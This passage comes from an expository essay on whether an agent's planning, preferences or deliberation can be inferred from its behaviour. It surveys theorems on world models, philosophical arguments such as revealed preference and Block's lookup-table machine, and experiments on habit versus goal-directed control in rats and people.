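The result is still stronger evidence than good performance in one hospital, where a short rule might be enough, but it is hard to obtain. Levine lists as an open problem how many experiments an observer would need if each showed a single action instead of the whole policy. The observer must also know the utilities in advance, so the ambiguity between goals and beliefs remains.

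### Agents that can pursue many goals

The doctor's choice of treatment doesn't change how common the condition is, but most agents act in ways that affect what they face next. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Everitt and Abel, 2025) deals with such agents. Its theorem applies to an agent that can be given a wide range of multi-step goals and achieves them reasonably well compared with the best possible policy. The agent's policy then determines the probability that each action will lead from one state to another, and the paper gives an algorithm for extracting these probabilities.

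The mouse on ice illustrates why long goals are informative. When it tries to go right, it slips and goes left a quarter of the time. Suppose an experimenter could ask it to try 100 times and to bet beforehand on whether more than *k* attempts will succeed. A competent mouse would bet yes when *k* is 60 and no when *k* is 90, switching at about 75. From that switch, the experimenter could infer that the mouse's policy reflects a success rate of about 0.75.

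The estimate is approximate because a mouse can do reasonably well overall while betting wrongly when the two chances are close. Levine reports that the error in each probability is at most proportional to 1/√*n* for goals that chain *n* sub-goals. Going from 100 sub-goals to 400 would halve the limit on the error. The result holds even for agents that usually fail, presumably because even the best possible policy usually fails at some long goals.

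An agent that looks only one step ahead reveals much less. Richens, Everitt and Abel prove that such an agent can be optimal without learning the probabilities. The mouse only has to know that right is better than left, and it would make the same choice whether the chances were 70% and 30% or 60% and 40%. They note that theorems like Savage's usually concern short-sighted choices like this.

The theorem applies equally to an agent that plans and to one that looks up its responses in an enormous table, and the extraction algorithm would recover the same probabilities from both. Inferring that an agent plans because it handles long and varied goals therefore also requires assuming that its memory is limited, since a stored response for every goal would take up a great deal of room. The inference is reasonable for a mouse or a computer with limited memory.

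### Predicting behaviour in new settings

Observers usually have a record of an agent's behaviour in only a few settings and want to know what it will do elsewhere. In *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) assume that a world model guides the agent's behaviour, and derive bounds on what the agent might do in an environment where nobody has observed it.

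The doctor example shows why an observer may only be able to find bounds. Suppose a quarter of the patients in a hospital have a rash. The hidden condition affects 80% of the patients with a rash and 20% of the others. The doctor gives treatment A to patients with a rash and treatment B to everyone else. Then a new soap gives every patient a rash. If the doctor thinks the condition causes the rash, the new rashes carry no information about who has the condition. The share of patients with the condition is still 35%, which is below the switch point of 43%, so the doctor should give everyone B. If the doctor thinks the rash causes the condition, the doctor should expect 80% of the patients to have it now and give everyone A.

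The two doctors would have acted identically before the soap arrived, however long an observer had watched them. The record therefore doesn't determine what either will do next, even if the observer knows their goal and assumes they choose perfectly. Other records can be more informative if the observer also knows that one of these two causal models is right. If only 10% of the patients without a rash had the condition, the doctor's choice would still be uncertain. But if 40% of them had it, the overall share would be 50%, and both models would recommend A.

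Bellot and colleagues present their bounds as a theoretical limit on predicting agents from behavioural data alone, and consider what this means for the safety of AI systems in situations that nobody can test thoroughly beforehand. Their analysis assumes that the agent has a world model, so a successful prediction doesn't prove that it has one. A doctor who follows a printed list of treatments would be just as predictable in the first hospital, but an observer would have to find out whether the list mentions the soap to predict what that doctor will do about it.

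## Philosophical arguments about whether behaviour is enough

A doctor who thinks about each patient and one who follows a printed list may make the same decisions across a whole hospital. Most people would say that only the first is reasoning. Some economists think the difference is outside the scope of economics, and some philosophers think that having beliefs and desires just means behaving in ways that others can interpret. Wong (2025), in *Interrogating artificial agency*, compares this behavioural approach to the work of a field biologist who can only watch and interact with an unknown species. People who take the architectural approach work more like physiologists, looking for the internal mechanism that makes action possible.

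### Preferences as patterns of choice

Beck (2024), in *The Specter of Revealed Preference Theory*, describes how Paul Samuelson set out in 1938 to rid economics of preferences and utility, which nobody could observe. He wanted to start from restrictions on choices alone. The best known is the weak axiom of revealed preference: someone who chooses tea when they could have had coffee never chooses coffee when they could have had tea. In 1950 Hendrik Houthakker added a further restriction and showed that Samuelson's approach then had the same implications for what people buy as the approach based on utility. Sydney Afriat later showed how to construct a utility function from a finite list of choices. Utility therefore returned to economics as a summary of what people choose.

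"Revealed preference" can refer to these methods, to the claim that choices are the only evidence economists should use, or to the claim that a preference is just a pattern of choice. Someone can use the methods without accepting either claim. Faruk Gul and Wolfgang Pesendorfer went beyond the methods in their 2008 defence of "mindless economics". Dietrich and List (2016), in *Mentalism versus behaviourism in economics*, attribute to them the view that only choices can test an economic theory, and that theories that imply the same choices are equivalent. On this view, it doesn't matter whether an economist says Ruth takes her umbrella because she hates getting wet or because she thinks rain is likely, as long as both explanations imply the same choices.

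### The polite guest

The economist Amartya Sen gave an example of what behaviour alone leaves out. A dinner guest who is offered a bowl with one apple takes nothing, but would have taken an apple if there had been two.

These choices violate the weak axiom. The first seems to reveal that the guest prefers nothing to an apple, and the second that the guest prefers an apple to nothing. No preference ordering of "this apple", "that apple" and "nothing" fits both. But the guest may have switched because they think it rude to take the last apple. If the options are described with that in mind, the guest has a consistent ordering, which ranks "take an apple and leave one" first, "take nothing" second and "take the last apple" third. Sen concludes that an observer can't judge whether choices are consistent without knowing something about the chooser's aims or values.

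Redescribing the options can also make inconsistent choices look consistent, as it did for the trader who supposedly enjoyed swapping fruit. More observations help, because a guest's different possible reasons for leaving the last apple lead to different choices elsewhere. The guest may be polite, may suspect that an apple nobody else took is bad, or may have learned as a child never to take the last of anything.

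| Reason for leaving the last apple | Everyone else has had an apple | The host brings out a single fresh apple |
|---|---|---|
| Wants to leave it for someone else | Takes it | Leaves it |
| Suspects that it is bad | Leaves it | Takes it |
| Follows a childhood rule | Leaves it | Leaves it |

A merely erratic guest would show no stable pattern. An observer can therefore learn a good deal from these tests about what the guest cares about, but less about whether the guest is thinking. A child who had learned the rule "never take the last one unless everybody has had one" would behave just like the first guest. Somebody presumably had a reason for that rule, but it may have been a grandparent rather than the child.

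### Whether preferences are real states

Dietrich and List defend mentalism, the view that preferences and beliefs are real states of an agent, just as electrons are real although nobody sees them directly. They argue that even if choices were the only evidence economists had, it wouldn't follow that economic theories are only about choices. Archaeologists, for example, dig up pots to find out how people lived, and their theories are about the people. Dietrich and List also see no reason to exclude what people say or what happens in their brains, since the evidence available to a science can grow, as it did when microscopes improved.

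They also hold that we should normally believe in whatever our best theories require. If the best explanation of someone's choices includes beliefs and preferences, we have good reason to think that the person has them. They don't have to treat every difference between two theories as real. For example, we can change the units of utility without describing a different person. The difference between Ruth and Omar is of another kind, because we could ask them how likely they think rain is. Their answers might be wrong or dishonest, but they would still be evidence.

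The argument helps less in deciding which systems have these states, since beliefs and preferences can also explain what a thermostat does. Dietrich and List define mental states by their causal roles, a position called functionalism. *Functionalism and the role of psychology in economics* objects that functionalist hypotheses reduce to hypotheses about which inputs lead to which outputs. If so, functionalism can't distinguish the two doctors. A functionalist could reply by specifying the steps between input and output, but would then need evidence about those steps.

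### Thoma's defence of revealed preference

The usual objection to revealed preference is that choices reveal preferences only to someone who knows the chooser's beliefs. Beck cites the philosopher Johanna Thoma's example of Sam, who eats a spoonful of wasabi because she thinks it is avocado. An observer who concludes that Sam likes wasabi will predict her later choices badly. The philosopher Daniel Hausman argues that preferences must therefore be states that combine with beliefs to cause choices. He defines a preference as a total comparative evaluation, meaning a ranking by everything the agent considers relevant. He adds that people have preferences about things they never get to choose, such as who wins an election.

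*In defence of revealed preference theory* (Thoma, 2020) accepts that economists need to know some of an agent's beliefs, but only to describe the options. Sam chose what she took to be avocado, and that choice isn't odd. According to Beck, Thoma requires that a description of the options fit the agent's beliefs about them and include any perceived feature that would change the agent's choice. This works well for the dinner guest. If an economist finds that the guest's choice depends on whether the apple is the last one, she includes this in the description, and the inconsistency disappears. She doesn't have to know whether the guest is polite or suspicious.

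Thoma has a further argument, which Beck also discusses. Suppose someone drinks coffee on most days because she likes the taste, but tea before an important meeting because she wants to stay calm. To fit both choices with one consistent ordering, an economist has to rank options such as "coffee on a day with an important meeting". Most people never form an attitude to anything so specific. On an ordinary morning, the drinker thinks about the taste of coffee and not about meetings. This is a good reason to doubt that she consults the economist's ordering. She may have only a few simpler desires, with different ones coming to mind on different mornings.

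Beck replies that the preference could be the whole mechanism that makes someone drink coffee on some days and tea on others, whether or not they are aware of it. Beck also objects that knowing which features change someone's choices means knowing which features their preferences respond to, so Thoma has reintroduced the agent's motives without calling them motives. This objection seems only half right, because an economist can discover that a guest's choice depends on whether an apple is the last one without discovering why. But knowing the guest's motive would let the economist predict what the guest will do when the host brings out a single fresh apple, which the earlier choices alone would not.

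There is also a dispute about explanation. If a preference for tea is just a pattern of choosing tea, it can't cause anyone to choose tea. Vredenburgh (2020), in *A unificationist defence of revealed preferences*, answers that an explanation can unify what it explains without giving causes. An economist might explain many separate purchases, for example, by showing that they all fit one pattern. That may be enough for studying the demand for tea, but not for finding out whether somebody deliberated, because that is a question about what caused the choice.

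### Interpretation and realism

The philosopher Donald Davidson thought that even ordinary explanations of actions by reasons depend on causes. A guest may know that it would be polite to leave an apple uneaten, but leave it only because of a toothache. Politeness was a reason to leave the apple, but it was not why the guest left it.

Davidson thought that a fully informed interpreter could learn all there is to know about what someone believes. He imagined an interpreter who arrives among strangers without knowing their language, and has to work out what they mean and what they believe at the same time. To begin, the interpreter must assume that the strangers are mostly consistent and mostly right about their surroundings. Davidson called this assumption the principle of charity, and held that without it there would be no reason to ascribe beliefs to them at all. The principle resembles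 Dennett's rule of crediting a system with the beliefs it ought to have, but Davidson applied it more narrowly. He thought that only creatures with a language have beliefs, which excludes mice, while Dennett was willing to ascribe beliefs even to a thermostat.

For both philosophers, successful interpretation is part of what it is to have beliefs and desires. In *Can AI systems have free will?*, List (2025) accepts Dennett's method but treats successful interpretation as evidence of agency, not as part of what agency is. A driving licence is evidence that someone can drive, but the ability to drive doesn't consist in having a licence. Similarly, if we can explain a system well only by treating it as an agent, that is evidence that it really is one.

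List applies this to free will, which he takes to require three things. The system must act on states such as beliefs and desires, it must have alternatives to choose from, and those states must make the difference to what it does. He argues that AI systems could meet all three, even though a program's exact electronic state determines its next step. A description of the program's beliefs and goals may still leave several actions open, and he thinks this is the level at which alternatives matter.

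List doesn't want to ascribe free will to everything that someone could describe as choosing, so he requires the explanation in terms of choice to be clearly better than any other. A thermostat fails this test because a mechanical explanation is simple and complete. List thinks a chess computer fails too, because we can describe it as a rule that assigns a next position to every position on the board. This is less convincing, since nobody could write out that rule position by position, and the practical way to state it is to say how the program scores the moves it considers. List mentions this objection in a note. A program that examines its moves and compares where they lead seems a clearer case of choosing than much of what people do.

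List's test also doesn't detect deliberation. Explaining behaviour as a choice means assuming that the agent evaluates its options, but he allows the evaluation to be anything from slow and deliberative to fast and instinctive.

### The lookup-table machine

In 1981 the philosopher Ned Block described a machine that behaves intelligently without reasoning. Its programmers write down every sensible conversation that could be typed in an hour. When a judge types a remark, the machine finds a stored conversation that begins with that remark and types the next line. When the judge answers, it finds one that begins with all three lines, and so on. The judge would receive a sensible reply to any remark, but Block thought the machine was no more intelligent than a toaster.

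The machine is a stronger example than a rock that happens to fit a pipe, because it would also have replied sensibly to all the remarks the judge didn't make. If it isn't intelligent, intelligence can't be just a capacity to behave in a certain way. A follower of Dennett could accept that the machine has beliefs, since treating it as a believer predicts what it will type, but most people find that hard to accept once they know how the machine works.

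A common reply is that no such machine could exist. Suppose the judge makes 20 remarks in the hour and has 10,000 sensible things to say each time. The table then needs an entry for each of 10,000²⁰, or 10⁸⁰, possible conversations, which is roughly the number of atoms in the observable universe. Anything that really converses for an hour must therefore be doing something cleverer than looking up its replies. Block accepted that the machine was impossible in practice but thought this didn't matter, because he was attacking a claim about what intelligence is. Both sides can be right, since an impossible machine can refute a definition of intelligence even if conversation is still a good test for it.

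The reply about size is much weaker when the task is small. The doctor's printed list, for example, might fit on a page. In such cases, a machine that only looks things up is often easier to build than one that thinks.

Another reply is that the judge is really talking to the programmers, since they had to work out the machine's sensible answers. Block agreed that any intelligence the machine displayed was theirs. Behaviour can therefore be good evidence that reasoning took place somewhere, without being evidence that it is taking place now or in the system that is behaving. With animals it may not show even that much, because natural selection, which doesn't reason, may have produced their stored responses. A table of sensible conversations could also come about by pure chance, but this is too unlikely to matter in practice.

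### Goals that combine

Lookup tables also have trouble with new combinations of familiar goals. In *The syntax and semantics of goals*, Abel and Ho (2026) imagine a rat with a big cheese ahead of it and a small cheese on either side, one blue and one pink. The best route to the big cheese bends one way if the rat also wants the blue cheese, and the other way if it also wants the pink one. A rat that wanted all three and averaged the two routes would walk straight to the big cheese and miss both small ones. To do well, it has to combine the goals first and then work out a new route.

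If a rat does this the first time it wants all three, it isn't just blending two stored routes. It could still have a third route stored for that combination, although storing one for every combination of ten goals would take 1,023 routes.

Abel and Ho borrow a distinction from linguistics to separate the form of a goal from its meaning. Just as two sentences can describe the same event in different words, two goals with different forms can lead to the same behaviour. A person who wants to eat out less and one who wants to cook at home more may end up eating the same meals. The second goal is probably easier to plan with, because it is easier to think of one dish to cook than of all the restaurants to avoid. The form of a goal can therefore affect how an agent thinks without affecting what it does.

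They suspect that the meaning of any goal is a preference ordering of some kind. In reinforcement learning, they take it to be an ordering of policies. They report a proof that the usual form of reward, which depends only on the agent's current situation and not on its history, can't express all such orderings. For example, suppose a mouse runs laps past two junctions and always reaches the second, whichever way it turns at the first. It finds a policy acceptable only if it turns a different way at each. Left-then-right must then score higher than left-then-left, so turning right at the second junction must earn more than turning left there. But right-then-left must also score higher than right-then-right, so turning right at the second junction must earn less. No reward of this kind can meet both requirements. An observer who sees the mouse turn left and then right can easily invent a reward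 that fits, but that reward will misrepresent what else the mouse would accept.

### Acting for reasons without deliberating

The philosophers Nomy Arpaly and Timothy Schroeder argue that acting for a reason doesn't always require deliberation, so the fact that the rat or the guest acts for a reason wouldn't show that it deliberated. Deliberating is itself something people do voluntarily and for reasons. If acting for a reason always required deliberation, people would have to deliberate about whether and how to deliberate, and before that they would have to deliberate about doing so, without end. Some processes must therefore let people think and act for reasons without deliberating. Arpaly and Schroeder conclude that such processes are everywhere, and that deliberation is a valuable tool people use only some of the time. In conversation, for instance, people usually have reasons for what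 they say, but they rarely consider several sentences and pick one.

The regress would stop if deliberation could begin without the person having a reason to begin it, but then something other than deliberation would be starting the process. The argument seems sound, and it means that even excellent evidence that an agent acts for reasons is not evidence that it deliberates. An observer can't use the argument to work out which actions did involve deliberation.

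Arpaly and Schroeder are concerned with people. Pacherie (2026), in *Agency*, observes that philosophers who start from human intentional action struggle to give a positive account of simpler kinds of agency. Desmond, in *The Deliberation Model of Organismic Agency*, also starts from people, but uses a notion of deliberation that doesn't require a mind. His model is a judge passing sentence, who has no fixed outcome in mind, weighs conflicting considerations, and then decides. If the law set a 25% reduction for three mitigating factors and 30% for four, the judge would only be calculating, and whoever wrote the law would have done the deliberating. Desmond concludes that maximising utility isn't in itself deliberation, because nothing is left to decide once the utilities and the decision rule are in place.

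In animals, natural selection plays the part of the lawmaker. Desmond gives the example of a gazelle that is grazing when a lion approaches. It has evolved tendencies both to feed and to flee, and for a moment the two are in balance. If no inherited rule settles which should win, the gazelle itself does, and Desmond counts this as deliberation. The weighing may be just two mechanisms competing for control, so an organism without a nervous system could do it.

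Desmond considers the bacterium *E. coli*, which swims towards some chemicals, such as ribose, and away from others, such as leucine. When signals conflict, it sometimes pauses. The pause is consistent with balancing goals, but nobody yet knows whether inherited machinery also determines how the bacterium resolves the conflict, so Desmond leaves the question open. He is more hopeful about peahens. They almost never accept a peacock with too few eyespots on his tail, which looks like an inherited rule. Above that minimum, researchers have found no single feature that predicts which males they accept, and they could not explain why one peacock in the study mated nine times.

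With this kind of evidence, a rule nobody has found looks the same as no rule at all. Desmond accepts that a rule might exist, and says that observers have to judge each case on the evidence. He also argues that natural selection can't have settled an animal's response to a situation that none of its ancestors met. But simple rules often cover new situations. A thermostat, for example, will respond correctly to a temperature it has never registered. Desmond also cites a proof that some planning problems with incomplete information are undecidable, and infers that no set of commands could fully determine an animal's behaviour in them. But the proof shows only that no algorithm can find the best plan for every such problem. A very simple program can still produce an animal's behaviour, as long as the behaviour doesn't have to be the best possible.

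Whether an observer can see deliberation depends heavily on how they define it. The table compares the everyday definition, Desmond's, and one in the spirit of Dennett.

| Deliberating means | Chess program that searches | Table that makes the same moves | Bacterium with conflicting signals | What an observer needs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comparing candidate actions by their expected results | Yes | No | Probably not | Evidence about the process behind the action |
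| Weighing goals when no inherited or designed rule settles the matter | No | No | Unknown | Knowledge of what evolution or the designers had already settled |
| Behaving in a way that is easiest to predict as a comparison of options | Yes | Yes | Perhaps | Behaviour alone |

Only the last definition lets an observer establish deliberation from behaviour alone, and it does so by counting the lookup table as deliberating. Desmond's definition has the odd result that a program that compares millions of positions never deliberates, while a bacterium that foresees nothing might. His definition may still be useful to biologists who want to know how much of an animal's behaviour its ancestry explains, but that is a different question from whether the animal thought before it acted.

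### Mistaken attributions of moral status

Kagan, Earp and colleagues (2025), in *A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency*, warn that people who infer agency from behaviour alone may mistake mimicry for agency. They may then wrongly hold a machine morally responsible for what it does, or treat it as something whose interests matter morally.

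Kagan and colleagues argue that whether a system can be an agent depends on how it processes information. The simplest systems, such as an ordinary thermostat, only react to their current input. Others have a memory but always use it in the same way. Systems in a third class change how they process information as a result of what they have done, and the paper argues that nothing below this class can be an agent. Block's machine would fail this condition, because it uses the earlier conversation but never changes how it uses it. A chess program that searches well but doesn't learn would also fail, which suggests that the condition may be too strict. The boundary between the second and third classes is also unclear, because a program that learns is still a fixed program working on a changing memory. Whether its rules have changed depends on what the observer counts as a rule and what as memory.

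Observers can also fail to recognise agency that is present. Kagan and colleagues point out that the best poker player may lose because of bad cards, and that a brain is no less capable of agency when its body can't carry out its intentions. Someone who judged a paralysed person only by their movements might conclude that the person was not an agent.

Even a correct judgement about agency wouldn't settle a system's moral status. List argues that a system could choose freely without having experiences, or have experiences without choosing anything. He also thinks that moral responsibility requires a capacity for moral thought, which most animals lack even if they have free will. If a being's interests count because it can suffer, we may owe more consideration to a mouse that acts entirely from habit than to a chess program that deliberates over every move.

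## Behavioural experiments on planning in animals and people

Psychologists have long tested whether an animal is acting from habit by setting up situations in which a habit and a plan would lead to different actions. In this research, a habit is a response strengthened by past reward, whatever the animal expects from it now. A goal-directed action depends on what the animal expects to get and how much it currently wants it. Researchers often call habitual control model-free and goal-directed control model-based, because only planning uses a world model.

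### Making the reward unpleasant

A rat that presses a lever for sugar pellets may do so because it expects sugar and wants some. Or it may expect nothing in particular, and press because each pellet that followed a press made pressing more likely. Both kinds of rat will press as long as they like sugar. If they come to dislike it while they are away from the lever, only the kind that expects sugar has a reason to press less.

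Adams and Dickinson (1981), in *Instrumental Responding following Reinforcer Devaluation*, trained hungry rats to press a lever for one kind of food and gave them another kind without their having to do anything. The experimenters then made some of the rats averse to the food they had worked for, and the rest averse to the other food. According to Balleine, Paredes-Olay and Dickinson (2005), in *Effects of Outcome Devaluation on the Performance of a Heterogeneous Instrumental Chain*, the rats had worked for sugar pellets, and injections of lithium chloride made them ill after eating. When the rats went back to the lever, which no longer produced any food, those averse to the food they had worked for pressed less than the others. This happened both when the rats had received the two foods on separate days and when the foods had alternated within each session.

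The test had to be run without food, because a rat that pressed the lever and got a nasty pellet would soon learn to stop, even if it had expected nothing. Illness might make any rat less active, but both groups had been ill, and Adams and Dickinson later confirmed that the two aversions were about equally strong. Nothing had happened at the lever to weaken a habit, so a habit would have been equally strong in both groups. The rats seem to have acted on a belief about which food the lever produced and on their current preference for it.

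Deliberation requires considering several candidate actions. If a lever reminds a rat of sugar and the thought of sugar disgusts it, the rat may stop pressing without considering anything else it could do, so stopping doesn't show that it deliberated. Some experimenters train rats to press two levers for two different foods and then make one of the foods unappealing. If a rat then favours the lever for the other food, its choice is consistent with having compared the two, but it may simply have been put off one lever.

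A rat may also keep pressing a lever without acting from habit. In the early 1990s, Balleine and Dickinson found that a single bout of illness after drinking sugar water reduced lever pressing only if the rats tasted the sugar again before the test. Apparently a rat doesn't discover that it no longer likes the sugar until it tastes it again. Until then, it may press because it correctly believes that the lever produces sugar and still expects to enjoy it. Robert Rescorla, however, found that rats reduced the relevant action without another taste.

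Balleine and colleagues thought the difference might depend on how close the action is to the food. They trained 16 thirsty rats to perform two actions to get sugar water. Half had to press a lever and then pull a chain, and the other half had to do the reverse. Eight rats then got an injection that made them ill straight after they drank the sugar water. The other eight got the same injection six hours later, too late to put them off it. The next day, with no sugar available, the rats that had become ill immediately did less of the later action but just as much of the earlier one. In a second experiment, rats that had tasted the sugar again did less of the earlier action as well. Balleine and colleagues conclude that a more direct process influences an action close to the food, while an earlier action depends on what the rat has learned about how much it likes the food. A drop in pressing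 is therefore better evidence of a goal when the rat has to do something else before it eats.

A rat may keep pressing a lever for food it would refuse to eat if it has had enough practice. *Context, attention, and the switch between habit and goal-direction in behavior* explains that actions can become habits through extended repetition. But *Expected Value of Control and the Motivational Control of Habitual Action* notes that many studies found no such change even after extensive training. In *On the interrelation between alcohol addiction–like behaviors in rats* (2022), rats pressed a lever for alcohol less right after drinking alcohol than right after drinking sugar water. This was true after 50 training sessions and after at least 100, although the effect grew in some rats and shrank in others.

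Turner and Balleine (2023), in *Stimulus control of habits*, note that researchers had no accepted test for whether a response is a habit. If an animal keeps responding after a reward loses its value, that shows only that one sign of a goal is missing. They therefore trained rats to make one response to one cue and a different response to another, rewarding both with the same food. After the food lost its value, the rats kept responding as before and still matched each response to its cue. This matching is more informative than persistence alone because it suggests that the cues were triggering the responses.

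### The two-step task

An experimenter can spoil a food only a few times. Daw, Gershman and colleagues designed a task for people in which the value of the options keeps changing, so that every trial is a small test (*Model-based influences on humans’ choices and striatal prediction errors*, 2011). Seventeen people did 201 trials each. On each trial, they chose between two symbols, here called A and B. A led to, say, a pink screen 70% of the time and a blue one 30% of the time, and B had the reverse odds. Each screen offered two more symbols, and choosing one of these either won money or didn't. The chance of winning with each symbol drifted slowly between 25% and 75%. The participants knew that A and B each usually led to a particular screen, but had to find out which.

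Suppose someone chooses A, unexpectedly lands on the blue screen, and wins. A habit learner becomes more likely to choose A again because it led to a win. A planner learns that the blue screen, which B usually leads to, is better than they thought. If the planner now puts the chance of winning at 60% on the blue screen and 50% on the pink one, A gives a 53% chance of winning (0.7 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.6) and B gives 57%, so the planner may switch to B.

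| Last trial | Habit learner | Planner |
|---|---|---|
| Usual screen, won | More likely to repeat | More likely to repeat |
| Unusual screen, won | More likely to repeat | Less likely to repeat |
| Usual screen, lost | Less likely to repeat | Less likely to repeat |
| Unusual screen, lost | Less likely to repeat | More likely to repeat |

The participants' choices showed both patterns. Winning made them more likely to repeat their choice overall, but this effect depended on whether they had reached the screen by the usual route. Individually, 14 of the 17 participants showed the effect of winning, 10 showed the planner's pattern, and 7 showed both.

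Daw and colleagues then fitted a model in which a person works out a value for each symbol in both ways and combines them:

value = *w* × planned value + (1 − *w*) × habitual value

A weight *w* of 1 describes a pure planner and a weight of 0 a pure habit learner. The median weight was 0.39, and the middle half of the participants had weights between 0.29 and 0.59. In the example, suppose the win raises the habitual value of A to 0.6 and leaves that of B at 0.5. For a participant with the median weight, A is then worth 0.57 and B 0.53, so this person leans towards repeating A, although planning alone would favour B.

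In the model, people combine both values in the same proportions every time, so a weight of 0.39 doesn't mean that they planned on 39% of trials. But someone who planned carefully on some trials and acted without thinking on others might get a similar weight.

A low weight also doesn't show that someone can't plan, because the task gives people little reason to. In simulations in *Simple Plans or Sophisticated Habits?* (Akam, Costa and Dayan, 2015), the best habit learner won on 55.8% of trials, the best planner on 55.7%, and random choice on 50%. *When Does Model-Based Control Pay Off?* (2016) also found that planning brought no advantage in the original task. The weight therefore measures something closer to willingness than to ability. Using a new version of the task, *When models matter* (Held, Lesage and colleagues, 2025) concluded that people learn to adjust how they choose to the demands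 of their surroundings.

### Habits that look like plans

Akam and colleagues simulated a version of the task in which planning helps more, since animals tend to give up on effortful strategies that gain them little. In this version, A and B lead to their usual screens 80% of the time, and no further choice follows. One screen gives a reward 80% of the time and the other 20%, and these odds swap every 50 trials. The simulated planner won on 65% of trials and the habit learner on 59%.

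These changes also make it easier to mistake a habit for a plan. Someone could get the planner's pattern by following four fixed responses:

- After winning on the pink screen, choose A.
- After winning on the blue screen, choose B.
- After losing on the pink screen, choose B.
- After losing on the blue screen, choose A.

These responses match the planner's column in every row of the table. They work because a win on the pink screen suggests that pink is currently the better screen, and A usually leads to it. An animal that follows them picks the better symbol 80% of the time between swaps and wins on about 60% of trials overall. It could learn them by trial and error, as it might learn to go left when a light is on, and would then never have to work out where A or B leads.

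An experimenter can detect this strategy by checking whether earlier trials affect choices, because the four responses depend only on the last trial, while a planner's choices also reflect wins and losses from several trials ago. But Akam and colleagues describe another strategy that this test would not distinguish from planning. It keeps a running estimate, based on many trials, of which screen is currently better, and has one stored response for each possibility. In their simulations, this strategy won about as often as planning and produced very similar choices. They could still tell the two apart by fitting both models to the data, but they used ten simulated sessions of 10,000 trials each, far more than a person or an animal is likely to provide.

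This strategy is a difficult case for a definition of agency. An agent that follows it has a belief about which screen is better, acts on that belief and responds sensibly when the screens swap, all without deliberating.

Even a habit learner can show some of the planner's pattern in this version. The chance of reaching the unusual screen and winning there is only 4% (0.2 × 0.2) when it picks the better symbol, but 16% (0.2 × 0.8) when it picks the worse one. Wins on the unusual screen therefore tend to follow poor choices, which the learner was less sure of and is less likely to repeat whatever the outcome. Akam and colleagues show that researchers can correct for this by including in the analysis whether each choice was the better one at the time.

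Akam and colleagues don't think clever habits explain most of the results from people, who usually do only about 200 trials and know how the task works. The problem is more serious for animals, which need long training and so have time to discover shortcuts. People may discover them too. After much more practice, people can still choose as a planner would while doing a demanding second task, and Akam and colleagues suggest that by then these people may have replaced planning with stored responses.

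Some newer versions of the task may also make shortcuts easier. In *Disentangling the Component Processes in Complex Planning Impairments Following Ventromedial Prefrontal Lesions* (2025), people chose between two colours, each of which led to a particular pair of shapes 75% of the time. Only one of the four shapes had a high chance of reward at any time, so a win was a fairly good sign that the winning shape's pair was the one to aim for. A person could learn to respond to that sign directly.

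One remedy is to change where the choices lead. *The Anterior Cingulate Cortex Predicts Future States to Mediate Model-Based Action Selection* (2021) occasionally reversed the routes, so that A then led mostly to the screen B had led to before. After a reversal, a win on the pink screen is a reason to choose B, so the four fixed responses fail, while a planner only has to notice that the routes have changed. But an agent could still manage without planning if it estimated which screen was better and which routes were current, and stored a response for each of the four combinations. This strategy would be harder to learn, because neither estimate is useful without the other.

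### Planners that look like habit learners

Planners can also look like habit learners if they misunderstand the task. Feher da Silva and Hare (2018), in *Model-free or muddled models in the two-stage task?*, simulated agents that always planned but misunderstood how the task worked. One kind believed that an unlucky symbol halved their chances of winning on the next screen. Another kind learned much more from a win or loss after a usual transition than after an unusual one. The standard analysis wrongly classified both as mixtures of planning and habit.

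The agents that learned unevenly were much more likely to repeat their choice after winning by the usual route, but only slightly more likely to switch after winning by the unusual route. Averaged over both routes, winning made them more likely to repeat their choice, which the analysis counts as habit.

Feher da Silva and Hare also replaced the abstract instructions with a story about flying carpets or spaceships that gave a reason for the unusual transitions. The 45 participants had a median weight of 0.76 in one version and 0.79 in the other, compared with 0.39 in the original experiment and 0.27 in a later one with 206 people. According to the blog post *Model-free or muddled models in the two stage task?*, they had begun by studying habits. They rewrote the instructions after seeing choices that neither habit nor planning could explain, and didn't expect the evidence of habit to disappear.

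*Humans primarily use model-based inference in the two-stage task* (Hare and Feher da Silva, 2020) concludes that people who understand the task mostly plan, with little or no influence from simple habits. This may be too strong, because when 59 people later received the same instructions in another laboratory, their choices again showed a mixture of planning and habit. Excluding those who had misunderstood the task made no meaningful difference. Misunderstanding probably accounts for some of the apparent habit in earlier experiments, but perhaps not all of it.

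The evidence is clearer that explaining the task makes people plan more. Castro Rodrigues et al. (2022) studied people before and after telling them how a related task worked. At first, participants tended to repeat whatever had just been rewarded, and only a minority began to plan as they gained experience. Planning increased strongly after the explanation, to a similar degree in healthy volunteers and in people with obsessive-compulsive or other disorders. Many people who seemed to act from habit at first could therefore plan but lacked the world model they needed. Researchers still use the two-step task to compare people, as in *Dissecting the interplay of model-based control, impulsivity and compulsivity on self-control* (2026), whose participants did 500 trials with spaceships and aliens and knew how the task was structured. If some participants understand the instructions better than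 others, their scores will differ even if they are equally inclined to plan.

### How far ahead people look

Planning in the two-step task means looking one screen ahead. *Expertise increases planning depth in human gameplay* (van Opheusden, Kuperwajs and colleagues, 2023) used a board game to estimate how many moves ahead people think. Two players take turns placing pieces on a board of four rows and nine columns, and the first to get four in a row wins. The rules are simple, but there are about 12 million billion positions in which the game isn't over.

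The researchers wrote a program that plays the way they think people do. It gives each position a quick score by counting features such as unfinished rows. It then searches possible continuations, starting with the most promising, and drops those with low scores. In one illustration, a move's score falls from 2.3 to 0.3 once the program accounts for the opponent's best reply. The program also adds random noise to its scores and sometimes leaves out a feature, so that it makes humanlike mistakes.

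For each person, the researchers looked for the settings that best predicted that person's moves. These settings include the weight of each feature, how often the program overlooks a feature, and how many continuations it considers. If someone regularly blocks threats several moves away, a program that looks only one move ahead will predict their choices badly. The person's planning depth is the length of the line of best play that the fitted program finds, counting both sides' moves.

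In games among 40 people, the program correctly predicted 41% of the moves that the researchers hadn't used to fit it, far more than random guessing would. Van Opheusden and colleagues compared it with 22 alternative models and found that models that didn't look ahead could not predict people's choices well. Thirty observers who tried to tell the program's play from people's were right only 55% of the time.

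A model can fit people's moves for the wrong reason, so the researchers also checked it against other kinds of data. They added a rule that stops the search once further searching is unlikely to change the decision, and used the amount of searching to predict how long each person would take over each move. The predicted and actual times had an average correlation of 0.35. Unlike the theorem on response times, this prediction depends on a particular account of how people think. In another experiment, with ten people, the squares in the model's search corresponded fairly well to the squares the players looked at, with an average correlation of 0.54. A player who just recognised good moves would have less reason to look at squares that matter only several moves later.

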